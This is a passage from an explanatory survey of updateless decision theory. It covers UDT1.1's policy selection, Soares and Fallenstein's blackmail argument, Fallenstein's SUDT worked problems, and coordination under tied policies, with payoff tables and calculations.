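In a later exchange, Vladimir Slepnev, another LessWrong contributor, used two games to explain what the correction adds. He was considering versions of the theory that use formal proofs in place of M. In these versions, UDT1 searches for provable statements of the form "if all my copies that receive this input take this action, the payoff is such and such". UDT1.1 searches for similar statements about whole mappings.

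In the first game, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with buttons numbered 1 and 2. If both press button 1, each wins $100. If both press button 2, each wins $200. If they press different buttons, they win nothing. Both pressing 1 is a local optimum, because a player who switched alone would win nothing instead of $100. A player who takes the other's choice as fixed and expects it to be button 1 will therefore press button 1, even though both would win more by pressing button 2.

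UDT1 avoids this trap if Alice and Bob run the same algorithm and receive the same input. It can prove that pressing 1 leads to $100 and that pressing 2 leads to $200, because both players make the same choice. But if one room is red and the other blue, the players receive different inputs. The game then has the same structure as the coin game, and UDT1 with a pessimistic M can end up pressing button 1.

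In the second game, the experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two instructions may be the same or different. If both players obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and if neither does, they win nothing. This game has no worse local optimum to get stuck in, but Slepnev argued that UDT1 still fails. A player told to press 1 would need a proof that if everyone told to press 1 complies, the payoff is $500. No easy proof exists, because the other player may have been told to press 2, and the statement doesn't specify what a player does on that instruction. UDT1.1 considers the mapping "obey whatever the instruction", for which the proof is simple.

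The person he was arguing with wasn't convinced that the second game is hard for UDT1, because obeying seems better unless it makes the other copy less likely to obey. The payoffs support this doubt for versions that use probabilities. Suppose the four pairs of instructions are equally likely.

| Mapping | Expected payoff to each player |
|---|---|
| Obey both instructions | $500 |
| Obey one instruction and not the other | $175 |
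| Disobey both | $0 |

Let a be the probability that the algorithm obeys the other instruction if it obeys this one, and b the probability that it obeys the other if it disobeys this one. Obeying is worth 175 + 325a dollars and disobeying is worth 175b. Since b can't exceed 1, disobeying is never better, and the two tie only when a is 0 and b is 1. So UDT1 with an M that gives probabilities will obey, except perhaps when the two tie. The version that needs proofs fails in Slepnev's second game. Slepnev accepted that the difference between UDT1 and UDT1.1 might be less sharp with probabilities, and said that nobody could tell until someone had formalised M.

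He also changed Dai's number game so that both copies prefer one of the two winning arrangements to the other. This removes the tie between the best mappings, but UDT1 still can't find a proof that returning a given option on "1" leads to any particular payoff, so a better tie-breaking rule would not have fixed UDT1.

### Agents that want different things

Dai limited his repair to agents that already have the same code and preferences. Such agents rate every mapping alike, so they all arrive at the same f*. He had hoped that agents with different aims could also reach a good and fair outcome by considering the logical links between their choices. The number game led him to think those links might be too weak, since they weren't always enough even for an agent to coordinate with its own copy.

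Dai later gave a harder game to make the problem concrete. Two agents are identical except for their preferences, and each picks C or D. If they pick the same letter, both get 0. If they pick different letters, the one who picked D gets 5 and the other gets 4. They can't randomise. Each agent's favourite mapping has it playing D while the other plays C, so if each chooses its favourite, both play D and get 0. Dai saw no principled way for them to decide who should accept the 4. He suggested that a solution might have to begin with an explicit fair rule for merging the agents' preferences and a way of getting agents to join the arrangement.

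Nesov agreed that choosing in advance is easy to understand when the copies had a common past, because the agent that existed before the copying determines what both of them do. He found it much less clear how a copy that has seen "1" could affect one that has seen "2". But two agents with nothing in common can face the same coordination problem, and that case should presumably have a solution too. So he thought each copy should be able to solve the problem from its own position.

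### The argument that choosing policies never does worse

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gave a general argument for choosing policies. The paper is about artificial agents, and its main example is a case of blackmail. An AI system has grown rich on the stock market, and a researcher obtains its source code. He is honest and can perfectly predict any agent whose source code he has. He has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost both of them at least $150 million. Once he releases it, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the system can stop it only by sending him $100 million. He is very cautious and will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the system will pay.

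A system that follows CDT pays once the virus is out, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. A system that would refuse never receives the demand and loses nothing. As in Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT choosing in advance would instead build a system that refuses.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent that selects policies can always act as if it were updating on its observations, but an agent that updates can't always imitate one that selects policies. An updating agent's behaviour across all situations amounts to some mapping g. This mapping is one of the candidates UDT1.1 compares, and f* is the best of them, so EU(f*) is at least as high as EU(g).

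The inequality holds for expected utility under the prior, so the better policy can still lead to a worse outcome in some cases. Suppose the researcher always blackmails systems that would pay, and with probability r mistakenly blackmails a system that would refuse. The refusing system loses $150 million when he makes this mistake, so its expected loss is $150r million. A paying system always loses $100 million, so refusing is the better policy as long as r is below two thirds. But a system that is blackmailed and refuses still ends up $50 million worse off than one that paid.

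The argument also requires that an agent's payoff depend only on its mapping, not on how it arrived at that mapping. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a rule that always picks the alphabetically first act, and a predictor who rewards only agents that follow this rule. A UDT1.1 agent could make the same choices and still miss the reward. They consider such a problem unfair because it rewards agents for their decision procedure, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds only to what they decide. The search raises a similar difficulty if thinking uses up time or money. An agent that compares a million mappings can then end up poorer than one that compares two acts, even if both settle on the same behaviour.

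The blackmail case also doesn't distinguish UDT1.1 from UDT1. The only input that matters is the one in which the virus is out, and UDT1 already refuses on that input because the researcher's prediction depends on its output. The case supports not updating, while the number game and the coin game support choosing all the outputs together.

Selecting policies isn't enough on its own, as Soares and Fallenstein show with a problem they call retro blackmail. The researcher has the system's original source code, and the system can rewrite itself after he gets the code but before he decides whether to blackmail it. The system would do better to rewrite itself to refuse, because the researcher would predict this and leave it alone. But a system that reasons causally treats his prediction as beyond its control, because he bases it on the old code. If it expects him to predict that it will pay, it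 concludes that rewriting itself would only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million, and it might pay as much as $49 million to avoid the rewrite. Even a version of CDT that selects policies therefore pays the blackmailer. To refuse, the agent must also treat its choice as determining what the researcher finds when he works through the original code, which is the other half of Dai's proposal.

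Like UDT1, the printed formula of Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) selects one act for the observations the agent has actually made, without updating on them. In a footnote, they say they prefer a version that chooses among policies instead of acts, and that the difference matters only in certain dilemmas with several agents, none of which appear in their paper. Dai's number game is such a dilemma, and the printed formula handles it no better than UDT1 does. Unlike Dai's theory, FDT works out consequences by having the agent imagine changing one node in a graph of what depends on what. According to a remark by Soares that *Updateless Decision Theory* quotes, Dai doesn't endorse this approach and hopes to derive the consequences from conditional probabilities, given a good account of uncertainty about mathematics.

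### What counts as input

UDT1.1 sets the input aside before it chooses, so the input has to be specified. In Dai's story, the agent hears her number before she hears about the prizes. One commenter objected that by the time she learns of the prizes, she can no longer choose a whole function, because she has already seen the 1 and can only decide what to do on "1".

McAllister replied that receiving an input is different from processing it. He imagined an agent that stores the input externally without looking at it, chooses a mapping, and only then reads the input. Both copies choose before reading, so they choose the same mapping. In his view, the agent then follows the mapping because that is what its program does, not because it is keeping an earlier promise.

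The commenter then asked what happens if learning the number changes what the agent wants. Suppose copy 1 dies if the letters match and copy 2 dies if they differ. Once they know their numbers, copy 1 wants the letters to differ and copy 2 wants them to match. The commenter would choose at random in that case, so that the other copy couldn't exploit her. McAllister thought the possibility of such a change made it even more important to choose the mapping first, because a later self with different aims might work against the present one.

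They eventually agreed to define the input as whatever the agent has not yet received or processed. Everything else the agent knows belongs to its program and may already have shaped its probabilities and utilities. McAllister's one reservation was that an agent whose probabilities or utilities change is better described as having been replaced by a different agent.

On this definition, the result can depend on what counts as input and what counts as program. If the number is part of the input, the copies share a program and coordinate. If a programmer instead builds the number 1 into one copy and the number 2 into the other, their programs differ, and Dai's repair no longer guarantees that they will choose the same mapping. His own definition of the input avoids this problem by including all of the agent's memories. The order in which she learns the number and the rules doesn't matter, since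 both are in the input and she sets both aside when choosing the mapping. But that mapping must cover every problem she might ever face, and she must choose it using a prior that doesn't yet reflect which one she is in.

Nesov doubted that a mapping could represent a strategy when the agent acts, sees how the world responds and then acts again. Dai pointed out that each new input contains the agent's entire memory of the past, so a single mapping can assign a separate output to every stage. Soares and Fallenstein take the set of possible observations as given and list the question of what counts as an observation among the open problems.

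## SUDT, 2014: the definition and three worked problems

UDT1.1 depends on M, a subroutine for mathematical judgement that nobody knew how to write. Slepnev's versions replaced M with formal proofs, which are cumbersome for small puzzles. Yet LessWrong readers often agreed on what UDT recommends, because they worked it out with a short mental calculation that didn't require M. In *SUDT* (2014), Fallenstein wrote out that calculation in full.

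Fallenstein called SUDT a toy theory, "most definitely not a replacement for UDT". The post was for readers who didn't already know the simple mathematics, so that they wouldn't have to work it out from the longer, vaguer posts on UDT. SUDT's main use was for anthropic problems, which ask what an observer should conclude from the fact that she exists, or that she is in one place rather than another.

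### The parts of a problem

Stating a problem in SUDT requires every item in this table. The last column shows each item for the example of the walker with the umbrella and the forecast.

| Part | Symbol | Umbrella example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds | ω | The four combinations of forecast and weather |
| Prior | P(ω) | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 |
| Situations | s | Hearing "rain", hearing "dry" |
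| Actions open in each situation | A(s) | Take the umbrella, leave it |
| Policies | π | The four ways to assign an action to each forecast |
| Outcomes | | Carrying the umbrella, getting wet, staying dry with free hands |
| Outcome function | o(ω, π) | What happens to her in world ω if she follows π |
| Utility | u | 5, 0 and 10 |

An outcome includes every feature of what happens that matters to the agent's final goals, and nothing else. The rule is to choose the policy π that maximises

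E[u(o(ω, π))] = sum over ω of P(ω) × u(o(ω, π))

Here ω is the true world. The agent doesn't know which one that is, so she averages over all of them using the prior. For the policy of taking the umbrella only on "rain", the sum is 0.5 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 6, as before.

The outcome function takes a whole policy rather than a single action, so what happens in a world with a "rain" forecast may depend on what the agent would have done if the forecast had been "dry". The umbrella example has no such dependence, but every problem with a predictor does.

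Adding a constant to all the utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the ranking of policies. Each of Fallenstein's three problems has only one good and one bad outcome, so we can give the good one a utility of 1 and the bad one a utility of 0. The expected utility of a policy is then the probability that it leads to the good outcome.

### What SUDT simplifies in UDT1.1

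The two formulas have the same structure, and SUDT keeps Dai's 2010 correction, since the agent still compares complete policies. The formulas differ mostly in what whoever states the problem has to supply.

| | UDT1.1 | SUDT |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent doesn't know | How the world programs would run, including the mathematics of it | Which listed world is the true one |
| What she compares | Mappings from every possible input to an output | Policies for a listed set of situations |
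| How she finds the consequences | M gives a probability to each combination of histories | o gives one definite outcome for each world |
| What she values | Whole combinations of histories | Single outcomes |

UDT1.1 relies on M to infer that a predictor's forecast depends on the agent's choice, whereas in SUDT whoever states the problem writes that dependence into o. Removing M also removes uncertainty about mathematics, leaving only ordinary uncertainty about the world.

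The last row also restricts the preferences an agent can have. In UDT1.1, an agent can want at least one of two worlds to go well without caring whether both do. In SUDT, each world contributes its own term to a sum, so the value of a good outcome in one world can't depend on what happens in another. Dai had already treated this as the special case in which his formula reduces to weights and separate utilities.

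Dai's number game in this form has one world, two situations ("1" and "2") and four policies, two of which earn $20. SUDT picks out those two as the best but has no rule for choosing between them.

### A mugging with a one-in-a-thousand coin

Fallenstein's first problem is a version of Nesov's counterfactual mugging with a biased coin and much higher stakes. Fallenstein had wondered whether the small sums of money in the original made people think about it differently than they would if something important were at risk.

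Omega tosses a coin that has a 1/1000 chance of landing heads. It lands heads, and Omega tells the agent this and asks her to answer H or T. If she answers H, Omega will create an AI that is friendly to humanity, and if she answers T, Omega will destroy the world. Before the toss, Omega predicted how she would answer if the coin landed heads. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have created the friendly AI if it had predicted T, and destroyed the world if it had predicted H or couldn't make a confident prediction, so she gains nothing by being unpredictable.

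The problem has two worlds, heads and tails, with probabilities 0.001 and 0.999. It has one situation, in which Omega says that the coin fell heads, with two available actions, so there are two policies.

| Policy | Outcome on heads | Outcome on tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer H | Good | Bad | 0.001 |
| Answer T | Bad | Good | 0.999 |

SUDT recommends T. An agent who updates answers H once she learns that the coin fell heads, because H is then certain to save the world and T is certain to fail. But Omega can predict that she would do this, so it destroys the world if the coin falls tails, which happens in 999 cases out of 1,000.

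Fallenstein's agent has to knowingly bring about the end of the world because of what would have happened had a coin fallen the other way. The calculation favors this act more strongly than it favors giving up $100 in Nesov's problem, but the act is much harder to accept.

The recommendation doesn't require a perfect Omega. Suppose that on tails Omega misjudges the agent with probability e, whichever policy she follows. We can represent this by splitting the tails world into one where Omega judges her correctly and one where it doesn't. Answering T then succeeds with probability 0.999 × (1 − e), and answering H with probability 0.001 + 0.999 × e. T is better as long as e is below about 49.95%.

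### Ten people and a charity

The conflict in the mugging can also arise without a predictor. A LessWrong contributor writing as Psy-Kosh found it in a problem that has no copies either, only a group of people who want the same thing. *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* restates the problem with ten people who care about a charity.

They sit in separate rooms while someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, becomes a "decider". If it lands tails, nine of them do. Each person learns only whether she is a decider herself, and each decider then says "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say yea, the charity receives $1,000 on tails but only $100 on heads. If they all say nay, it receives $700 either way. If they disagree, it receives nothing.

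Suppose the ten people could agree on a plan beforehand. If they all say yea, the expected donation is 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550. If they all say nay, it is $700, so they should say nay.

One of them then learns that she is a decider. This was nine times as likely on tails as on heads, so she gives tails a probability of 0.9. She calculates that yea is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, more than the $700 for nay, and wants to switch. The post asked readers to find the mistake in one of the two calculations, and ruled out answering only that UDT requires the first.

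Several replies under the post explain part of what goes wrong. If all ten people guess the coin from their own status after the announcement, nine will be right and one will be wrong. On heads, the one who is wrong is the only decider. Each person can therefore be right 90% of the time while the group gets the larger yea payment only half the time.

Another reply pointed to the people who turn out not to be deciders, since they care about the charity too. A non-decider gives heads a probability of 0.9, so if everyone follows the yea plan, she expects a donation of only 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $100 = $190. Before the toss, each person has an even chance of becoming a decider, so her expectation is the average of $910 and $190, which is $550. The $910 is therefore a correct expectation for someone who knows she is a decider, but a poor basis for judging the plan, because the plan also determines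 what happens when she is not one.

One commenter suggested keeping the update but dividing the responsibility, since on tails a decider makes only a ninth of the decision. Another commenter calculated that yea is then worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110, and nay is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. These are a fifth of $550 and $700, so the options rank as they did for the group at the start. Dividing by nine cancels the ninefold weight that the update gave to tails.

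Another, simpler complaint was that a decider gets the $1,000 only if the other eight also say yea. The $910 calculation assumes that they will. This assumption matters even more in Fallenstein's version.

### A million people and one biased coin

In *SUDT*, Omega gathers a million people who all know the theory and puts each in a separate room. It tosses the same biased coin, which has a 1/1000 chance of heads. On heads, Omega asks all of them to answer H or T, and the outcome is good only if they all answer H. On tails, Omega asks only one person, chosen at random, and the outcome is good if she answers T. They all want the good outcome and agree on how much it is worth.

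There are now a million situations, one for each person Omega might ask. The worlds are heads, with probability 0.001, and a separate tails world for each person j whom Omega might pick, with probability 0.999/1,000,000 each. The outcome function is

o(heads, π) = good if π has everyone answer H, and otherwise bad

o(tails with person j, π) = good if π has person j answer T, and otherwise bad

A policy tells each of a million people to answer H or T, so there are 2^1,000,000 policies, a number with 301,030 digits. Nobody could list them. But the expected utility depends only on how many people would answer T, and this leaves about a million cases. Let k be that number. If k is 0, the group succeeds only on heads, with probability 0.001. If k is at least 1, heads is lost, and the group succeeds when the coin falls tails and Omega happens to pick one of the k, which has probability

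0.999 × k / 1,000,000

| People who would answer T | Probability of the good outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.000000999 |
| 1,001 | 0.000999999 |
| 1,002 | 0.001000998 |
| 500,000 | 0.4995 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 |

The best policy is for everyone to answer T. But if everyone's policy is H, nobody can improve the outcome alone. A single person who switches to T makes the whole group fail in the heads world and gains only the one-in-a-million chance that Omega will pick her on tails, so the probability of success drops by a factor of about 1,000. All H is therefore a deep local optimum, since at least 1,002 people have to switch together before the group is better off.

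An agent who improves a policy one situation at a time can get stuck on one that isn't the best. SUDT avoids this because it compares all H directly with all T. The ten people with the charity face a similar problem. If they all plan to say yea, the expected donation is $550. If one person switches to nay, it falls to $130, but if all ten switch, it rises above $550.

#### How an updater arrives at H

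Suppose Omega asks one of the million people for her answer. Before this, the odds of heads to tails were 1 to 999. Omega was certain to ask her on heads and had a one-in-a-million chance of asking her on tails. The odds are now 1 to 999/1,000,000, or about 1,001 to 1 in favour of heads.

She then reasons that the others are in the same position and know the same theory, so they will reach the same conclusion as she does. She now thinks the probability of heads is about 0.999, so she expects the group to succeed with that probability if they all answer H, and with a probability of about 0.001 if they all answer T. She and everyone else therefore answer H, and the group fails 999 times in 1,000.

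Her reasoning goes wrong because she both updates on the fact that Omega asked her and treats the others' choices as linked to her own. Neither step alone would cause the error.

Suppose first that she ignores the link, treating the other 999,999 policies as fixed and giving probability r to their all being H. After updating, answering H succeeds with probability of about 0.999 × r and answering T with probability of about 0.001, so she prefers H when r is above roughly one in a thousand. If she uses the prior instead, H adds 0.001 × r to the group's chance of success and T adds 0.000000999, which gives the same threshold. With the other policies fixed, her answer matters only in worlds where Omega asks her, so ignoring the other worlds doesn't change her choice.

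If she keeps the link and drops the update, she compares 0.001 with 0.999 and answers T.

When she takes both steps together, she counts the worlds unevenly. If the coin lands heads, she treats her choice as settling all million answers. By the same link, her choice also settles the answer when the coin lands tails and Omega picks someone else. Those tails worlds had a prior probability of almost 0.999, but the update removed them all because Omega does not ask her in them.

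Fallenstein called this the "probably counterfactual mugging". In the first problem, the agent answers T for the sake of a world that she knows isn't the actual one. Here she answers T for the sake of a large set of worlds, almost all of which she has ruled out. The only one she hasn't ruled out is the tails world in which Omega picked her, so for all she knows the coin did fall tails.

#### What the others will do

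SUDT gives a policy for a whole group, but each member controls only one answer. A later LessWrong post, *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, argues that this isn't a problem when everyone has the same utility function. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only her own choice. The best policy for the group must be a Nash equilibrium, because any change that improved one member's result would also improve the group's. The post concludes that a player can use UDT without assuming that the others use it too, and names Psy-Kosh's problem as one case this covers.

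That conclusion is too strong for the million people, because all H is also a Nash equilibrium. Someone who is sure that the rest will answer H, whatever she does, should answer H. If the others choose independently, H is better for her only when each one's chance of answering T is below about seven in a million. T is therefore nearly always the better answer among strangers who make up their own minds. The danger is greatest in a group whose members all reason the same way, because they can all make the same mistake. Fallenstein deals with this by stipulating that all million people know SUDT, which picks out a single best policy here. Fallenstein notes that when there are several best policies and the people can't talk, it may be unclear which one they should follow.

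### Green rooms and red rooms

Psy-Kosh's puzzle began as a reply to one by Yudkowsky, in which the people are 20 copies of a single agent. A fair coin, which stands for an unknown digit of pi, determines their rooms. On heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms, and on tails the numbers are reversed. The copies in green rooms must all say whether to pay $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. The agent cares about all her copies equally.

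If they accept, the copies together gain 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 on heads and lose 18 × $3 − 2 × $1 = $52 on tails. Beforehand, accepting is worth 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20, so the agent wants her copies to refuse. A copy who wakes in a green room may reason that heads now has a probability of 0.9. She then values the deal at 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60 and accepts it.

Fallenstein changed the numbers to match the other two problems. Omega makes a million copies of the agent and tosses the biased coin. On heads, it puts all of them in identical green rooms. On tails, it puts one in a green room and the rest in red rooms. It then asks every copy in a green room to answer H or T, and the outcome is good if the answer matches the coin.

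The copies in green rooms all have the same information, so there is only one situation. The copies in red rooms have nothing to decide and don't appear in the description. There are two worlds, heads with probability 0.001 and tails with probability 0.999, and two policies. Answering H gives the good outcome on heads and the bad one on tails, and answering T does the reverse. This is the same table as for the mugging, and SUDT recommends T for the same reason, which is that T gives the good outcome with probability 0.999 and H gives it with probability 0.001.

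The three problems look less alike to someone who updates.

| Problem | Situations | Odds of heads after updating | Success with H | Success with T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mugging | 1 | Certain | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| A million people | 1,000,000 | About 1,001 to 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Green and red rooms | 1 | About 1,001 to 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The odds in the last row are based on the assumption that a copy should treat herself as equally likely to be any of the million. Some people would say she learns nothing, because it was already certain that some copy would wake in a green room. On that view, heads still has a probability of 0.001, and a copy who updates answers T even without SUDT. This dispute about self-locating belief doesn't affect SUDT, because its calculation doesn't use the odds that a copy gives to heads after waking.

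Fallenstein doesn't reject the higher odds. In both versions with a mugging, Fallenstein regards updating as the right way to form beliefs about the world and thinks the error comes only from using those beliefs to calculate expected utility. The same could be true of the green rooms, so a copy might be right both to be nearly sure of heads and to answer T. One commenter thought this conceded too much and asked why the question of what to believe should mean anything apart from the question of what to do.

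Another commenter denied that an updater has to answer H in the green rooms, because each copy is responsible for only part of the decision. This is the division used for the charity, and the anthropics philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested it to Yudkowsky for the 20 copies. With a million copies, each is responsible for a millionth of the decision on heads and for all of it on tails. H is then worth about 0.999/1,000,000 to a copy and T about 0.001, so T is worth 999 times as much, the same ratio as under the prior.

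But the same repair fails in the mugging. No one is asked anything on tails there, so the update gives tails a probability of zero, and dividing up responsibility cannot change that. An updater who divides up responsibility therefore answers T in the green rooms and H in the mugging, even though the two problems have the same description in SUDT.

### What an SUDT description leaves out

That last result is possible because an SUDT description omits which situations anyone experiences in which worlds. To update on a situation, an agent has to know where it arises and how often. In the mugging, "Omega says that the coin fell heads" arises once on heads and never on tails. In the green rooms, "I am in a green room" arises a million times on heads and once on tails. The SUDT descriptions omit these facts, so they aren't enough to work out the updater's answer.

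Fallenstein acknowledged this and wrote that it hides why anyone might disagree with the recommendation. Someone who thinks that an agent should care only about the world she finds herself in accepts the arithmetic but objects to leaving out the fact that would have distinguished the two worlds. The answer T can't count as evidence against this view, because the omission produced it. Fallenstein defends the omission with a separate argument about copies that nobody ever experiences being. Commenters also pointed out that an agent who cares only about her own fate could write this into u and answer H, in full agreement with SUDT.

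#### Chance events

The outcome function returns a single outcome for each world and policy, so every chance event has to be part of the world. One commenter asked what happens if Omega tosses a coin only after seeing what the agent does, or tosses a different coin depending on her answer.

Such cases fit if each world includes the result of every toss that might take place. Suppose Omega tosses a coin with a 0.3 chance of success if the agent answers H, and another with a 0.6 chance if she answers T. There are four worlds, one for each pair of results, and o returns the result for the agent's answer. The worlds where H succeeds have a total probability of 0.3, and those where T succeeds have a total of 0.6. These totals are correct whether or not the two coins are independent, because the result of each policy depends on only one coin.

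This makes the list of worlds longer. If each of n policies leads to its own coin toss, there are 2ⁿ worlds, and each world lists a result for all n coins even though only one is tossed. The commenter proposed describing the problem as a one-player game instead, with the chance events placed where they occur.

A policy assigns one definite action to each situation, so if the agent wants to randomise, the randomness must also come from the world. For her to answer H half the time, the world has to contain a coin, and its result has to be part of the situation in which she chooses.

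#### The outcome function

The largest omission is where o comes from. In the mugging, the table already makes Omega's behaviour on tails depend on the agent's policy. Suppose someone instead describes Omega's prediction as a fact about the world. There are then three worlds: heads, tails with a prediction of H, and tails with a prediction of T. Let y be the probability that Omega predicted T, given tails.

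| Policy | Heads (0.001) | Tails, predicted H | Tails, predicted T | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer H | Good | Bad | Good | 0.001 + 0.999y |
| Answer T | Bad | Bad | Good | 0.999y |

Now H is better by 0.001, whatever y is, so SUDT recommends H. The agent follows the same rule and uses the prior without updating, but she gives the opposite answer. As with Dai's world programs, whoever writes down o has to decide before the calculation whether the prediction depends on the agent's choice.

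Soares and Fallenstein discuss policy selection and logical counterfactuals as two separate ideas. Logical counterfactuals describe what would follow if an algorithm returned something other than its actual output. SUDT includes a method for selecting policies but assumes that the logical counterfactuals are already given. In these three problems, Omega's response to each policy is clear enough from the story. But SUDT gives an agent no method for working out for herself whether a stranger's guess depends on her policy.

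The form of o also limits which problems one can state. The Arbital article *Updateless decision theories* says that such theories count a problem as fair if the agent's payoff depends on what she would do given any sense input. A theory that updates would count a problem as fair only if the payoff depends on what she does given the input she actually received. The outcome function o(ω, π) matches the wider class exactly. The outcome can depend on any part of the policy, including parts the agent never uses, but two agents with the same policy always get the same outcome in the same world. So o can't represent a predictor who rewards people for choosing alphabetically, because π doesn't include how the agent arrived at it.

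## When several policies are equally good

In each of Fallenstein's three problems, one policy beats all the others, so everyone who does the calculation arrives at the same policy. A game with two players shows why Fallenstein was wary of ties. The players sit in separate rooms and can't talk. Each picks A or B, and both win if they pick the same letter. The game has one world and two situations, one for each player.

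| Policy | First person | Second person | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | 1 |
| AB | A | B | 0 |
| BA | B | A | 0 |
| BB | B | B | 1 |

SUDT returns the set {AA, BB}, and its rule does not favor either policy. If the first person follows AA and the second follows BB, the first picks A and the second picks B. Together they have carried out AB and lost, even though each followed a best policy.

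Many ties are harmless. A person who chooses alone in a single situation can take any of the best policies. The same holds when the value of a policy splits into a separate term for each situation, as it did for the umbrella, because any mixture of best policies is then also a best policy. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that optimal policies are also interchangeable in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Ties cause trouble when one payoff depends on several choices jointly.

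The trouble grows quickly with the size of the group. Suppose that n people each pick at random among m best policies, and that no two of these policies agree in any situation. Whatever the first person picks, each of the other n − 1 people picks the same policy with probability 1/m. The group therefore acts on a single policy with probability

(1/m)ⁿ⁻¹ = m¹⁻ⁿ

If each person independently picks one of two equally good policies at random, with equal probability, the chance that everyone picks the same one is 1/2 for two people and 1/512 for ten. The group can do better if the policies require the same action in some situations, because people who pick different policies may still all act as one of them requires.

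### Copies that share a tie-break

Copies of one program can avoid the problem. In Dai's number game, AB and BA tie, but both copies choose AB because they search the policies in the same order.

Any order works, as long as both copies use the same one. If a programmer made the second copy search from the other end, it would find BA first and return A on input "2". The first copy would also return A, and they would win nothing. Sharing a program may not be enough if the program uses random numbers. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) describes learning programs whose separate runs can settle on incompatible policies, even when only the random seed differs.

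Copies that also have the same input always make the same choice, so they can win at AA/BB without a tie-break but can't win a game in which they must differ.

| Who chooses | Chance of success if they must match | Chance of success if they must differ |
|---|---|---|
| Copies with the same input | 1 | 0, or at most 1/2 with independent random devices |
| Copies with different inputs and a shared tie-break | 1 | 1 |
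| Strangers who pick at random | 1/2 | 1/2 |

### Schwarz's perfect duplicates

Schwarz, in *A puzzle for causal decision theory* (2008), describes a game in which two players are certain to make the same choice, though both would do better if they chose differently. Row and Column each choose option 1 or option 2. Both get 0 if they both choose option 1, both get 1 if they both choose option 2, and both get 2 if they choose differently. They know that they are perfect duplicates in duplicate surroundings in a deterministic universe, so they are certain to get either 0 or 1.

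Schwarz thought option 2 was the better choice but could not see how to reach that conclusion with causal decision theory. Suppose Row and Column both choose option 2. For Row to have chosen option 1 instead, a small miracle would have been needed in Row's brain but not in Column's. Column would still have chosen option 2, and both would have received a payoff of 2, so option 1 looks better to Row. If both choose option 1, the same reasoning makes option 2 look better.

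For UDT1 and SUDT there is only one situation, so the only policies are option 1, worth 0, and option 2, worth 1. Both theories recommend option 2. They don't consider the outcomes worth 2 because no policy leads to them. If the players had different inputs, the two asymmetric policies would tie at 2, and a shared tie-breaking rule would be enough to ensure that both players followed the same one.

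One commenter suggested tossing a coin, which seems to give each player an expected 1.25, and then noticed that it doesn't help. In a deterministic universe, duplicates toss two heads or two tails. Suppose instead that each player has a random device that works independently of the other's, and that each chooses option 1 with probability p. The expected payoff is

2 × 2p(1 − p) + 1 × (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p − 3p²

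This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. Each player could roll a die and choose option 1 on a 1 or a 2. The value of 4/3 is more than the 1 that option 2 guarantees, but well below 2.

In SUDT, the result of the roll must be part of the situation, so the players no longer always have the same input. They are still limited to 4/3 because neither can infer the other's roll from their own. A device that dealt one player a red card and the other a blue card would allow the policy "option 1 on red, option 2 on blue", which is worth the full 2. To play differently on purpose, the duplicates need a reliable difference between them, and Schwarz's story rules that out.

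#### The risk of a mistake

A month later, in *Ah, sh, push it!*, Schwarz traced his puzzle to papers Reed Richter published in the 1980s. In Richter's version, two people in separate rooms each have a button. If both push, each receives €10. If exactly one pushes, each receives €100. If neither pushes, each loses €1,000. Schwarz guessed that most people would push, since anyone who doesn't push risks losing €1,000 if the other person reasons the same way.

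Let r be the probability that the other person pushes, and suppose it doesn't depend on one's own choice. On average, pushing is worth 100 − 90r euros and leaving the button alone is worth 1,100r − 1,000 euros, so pushing is better unless r is above about 92.4%. If two people use the same policy with independent random devices, they do best by leaving the button alone about 7.6% of the time. Each then gets about €16.80 on average, compared with €100 if they could agree on who pushes.

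One way to break ties is to prefer the policy that loses the least value when someone makes a mistake. This rule helps when mistakes lose more value under some policies than others, as in Richter's game. In the AA/BB game, a single mistake under either policy produces a mismatch worth 0. If each person is as likely to make a mistake when intending A as when intending B, AA and BB still have the same value.

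### Teams that all use one strategy

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues give a more general theory of randomising in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022). They study games in which every player receives the same payoff and interchangeable players use the same strategy. In one example, one group of people needs a taxi home and another needs a taxi to work. The payoff is 2 if two identical taxis take different routes and 1 if they take the same route. Two policies tie at 2, but taxis that must follow the same strategy can't be sure of carrying out either. If each goes to work with probability p, the expected payoff is 1 + 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1.5 when p is 1/2.

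Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because if one tosses a fair coin, the other can expect 1.5 on either route. Emmons and colleagues prove that every locally optimal shared strategy is a Nash equilibrium, so no player can improve on it alone. A shared strategy is locally optimal if the team gains nothing when all the interchangeable players shift a little probability from one action to another.

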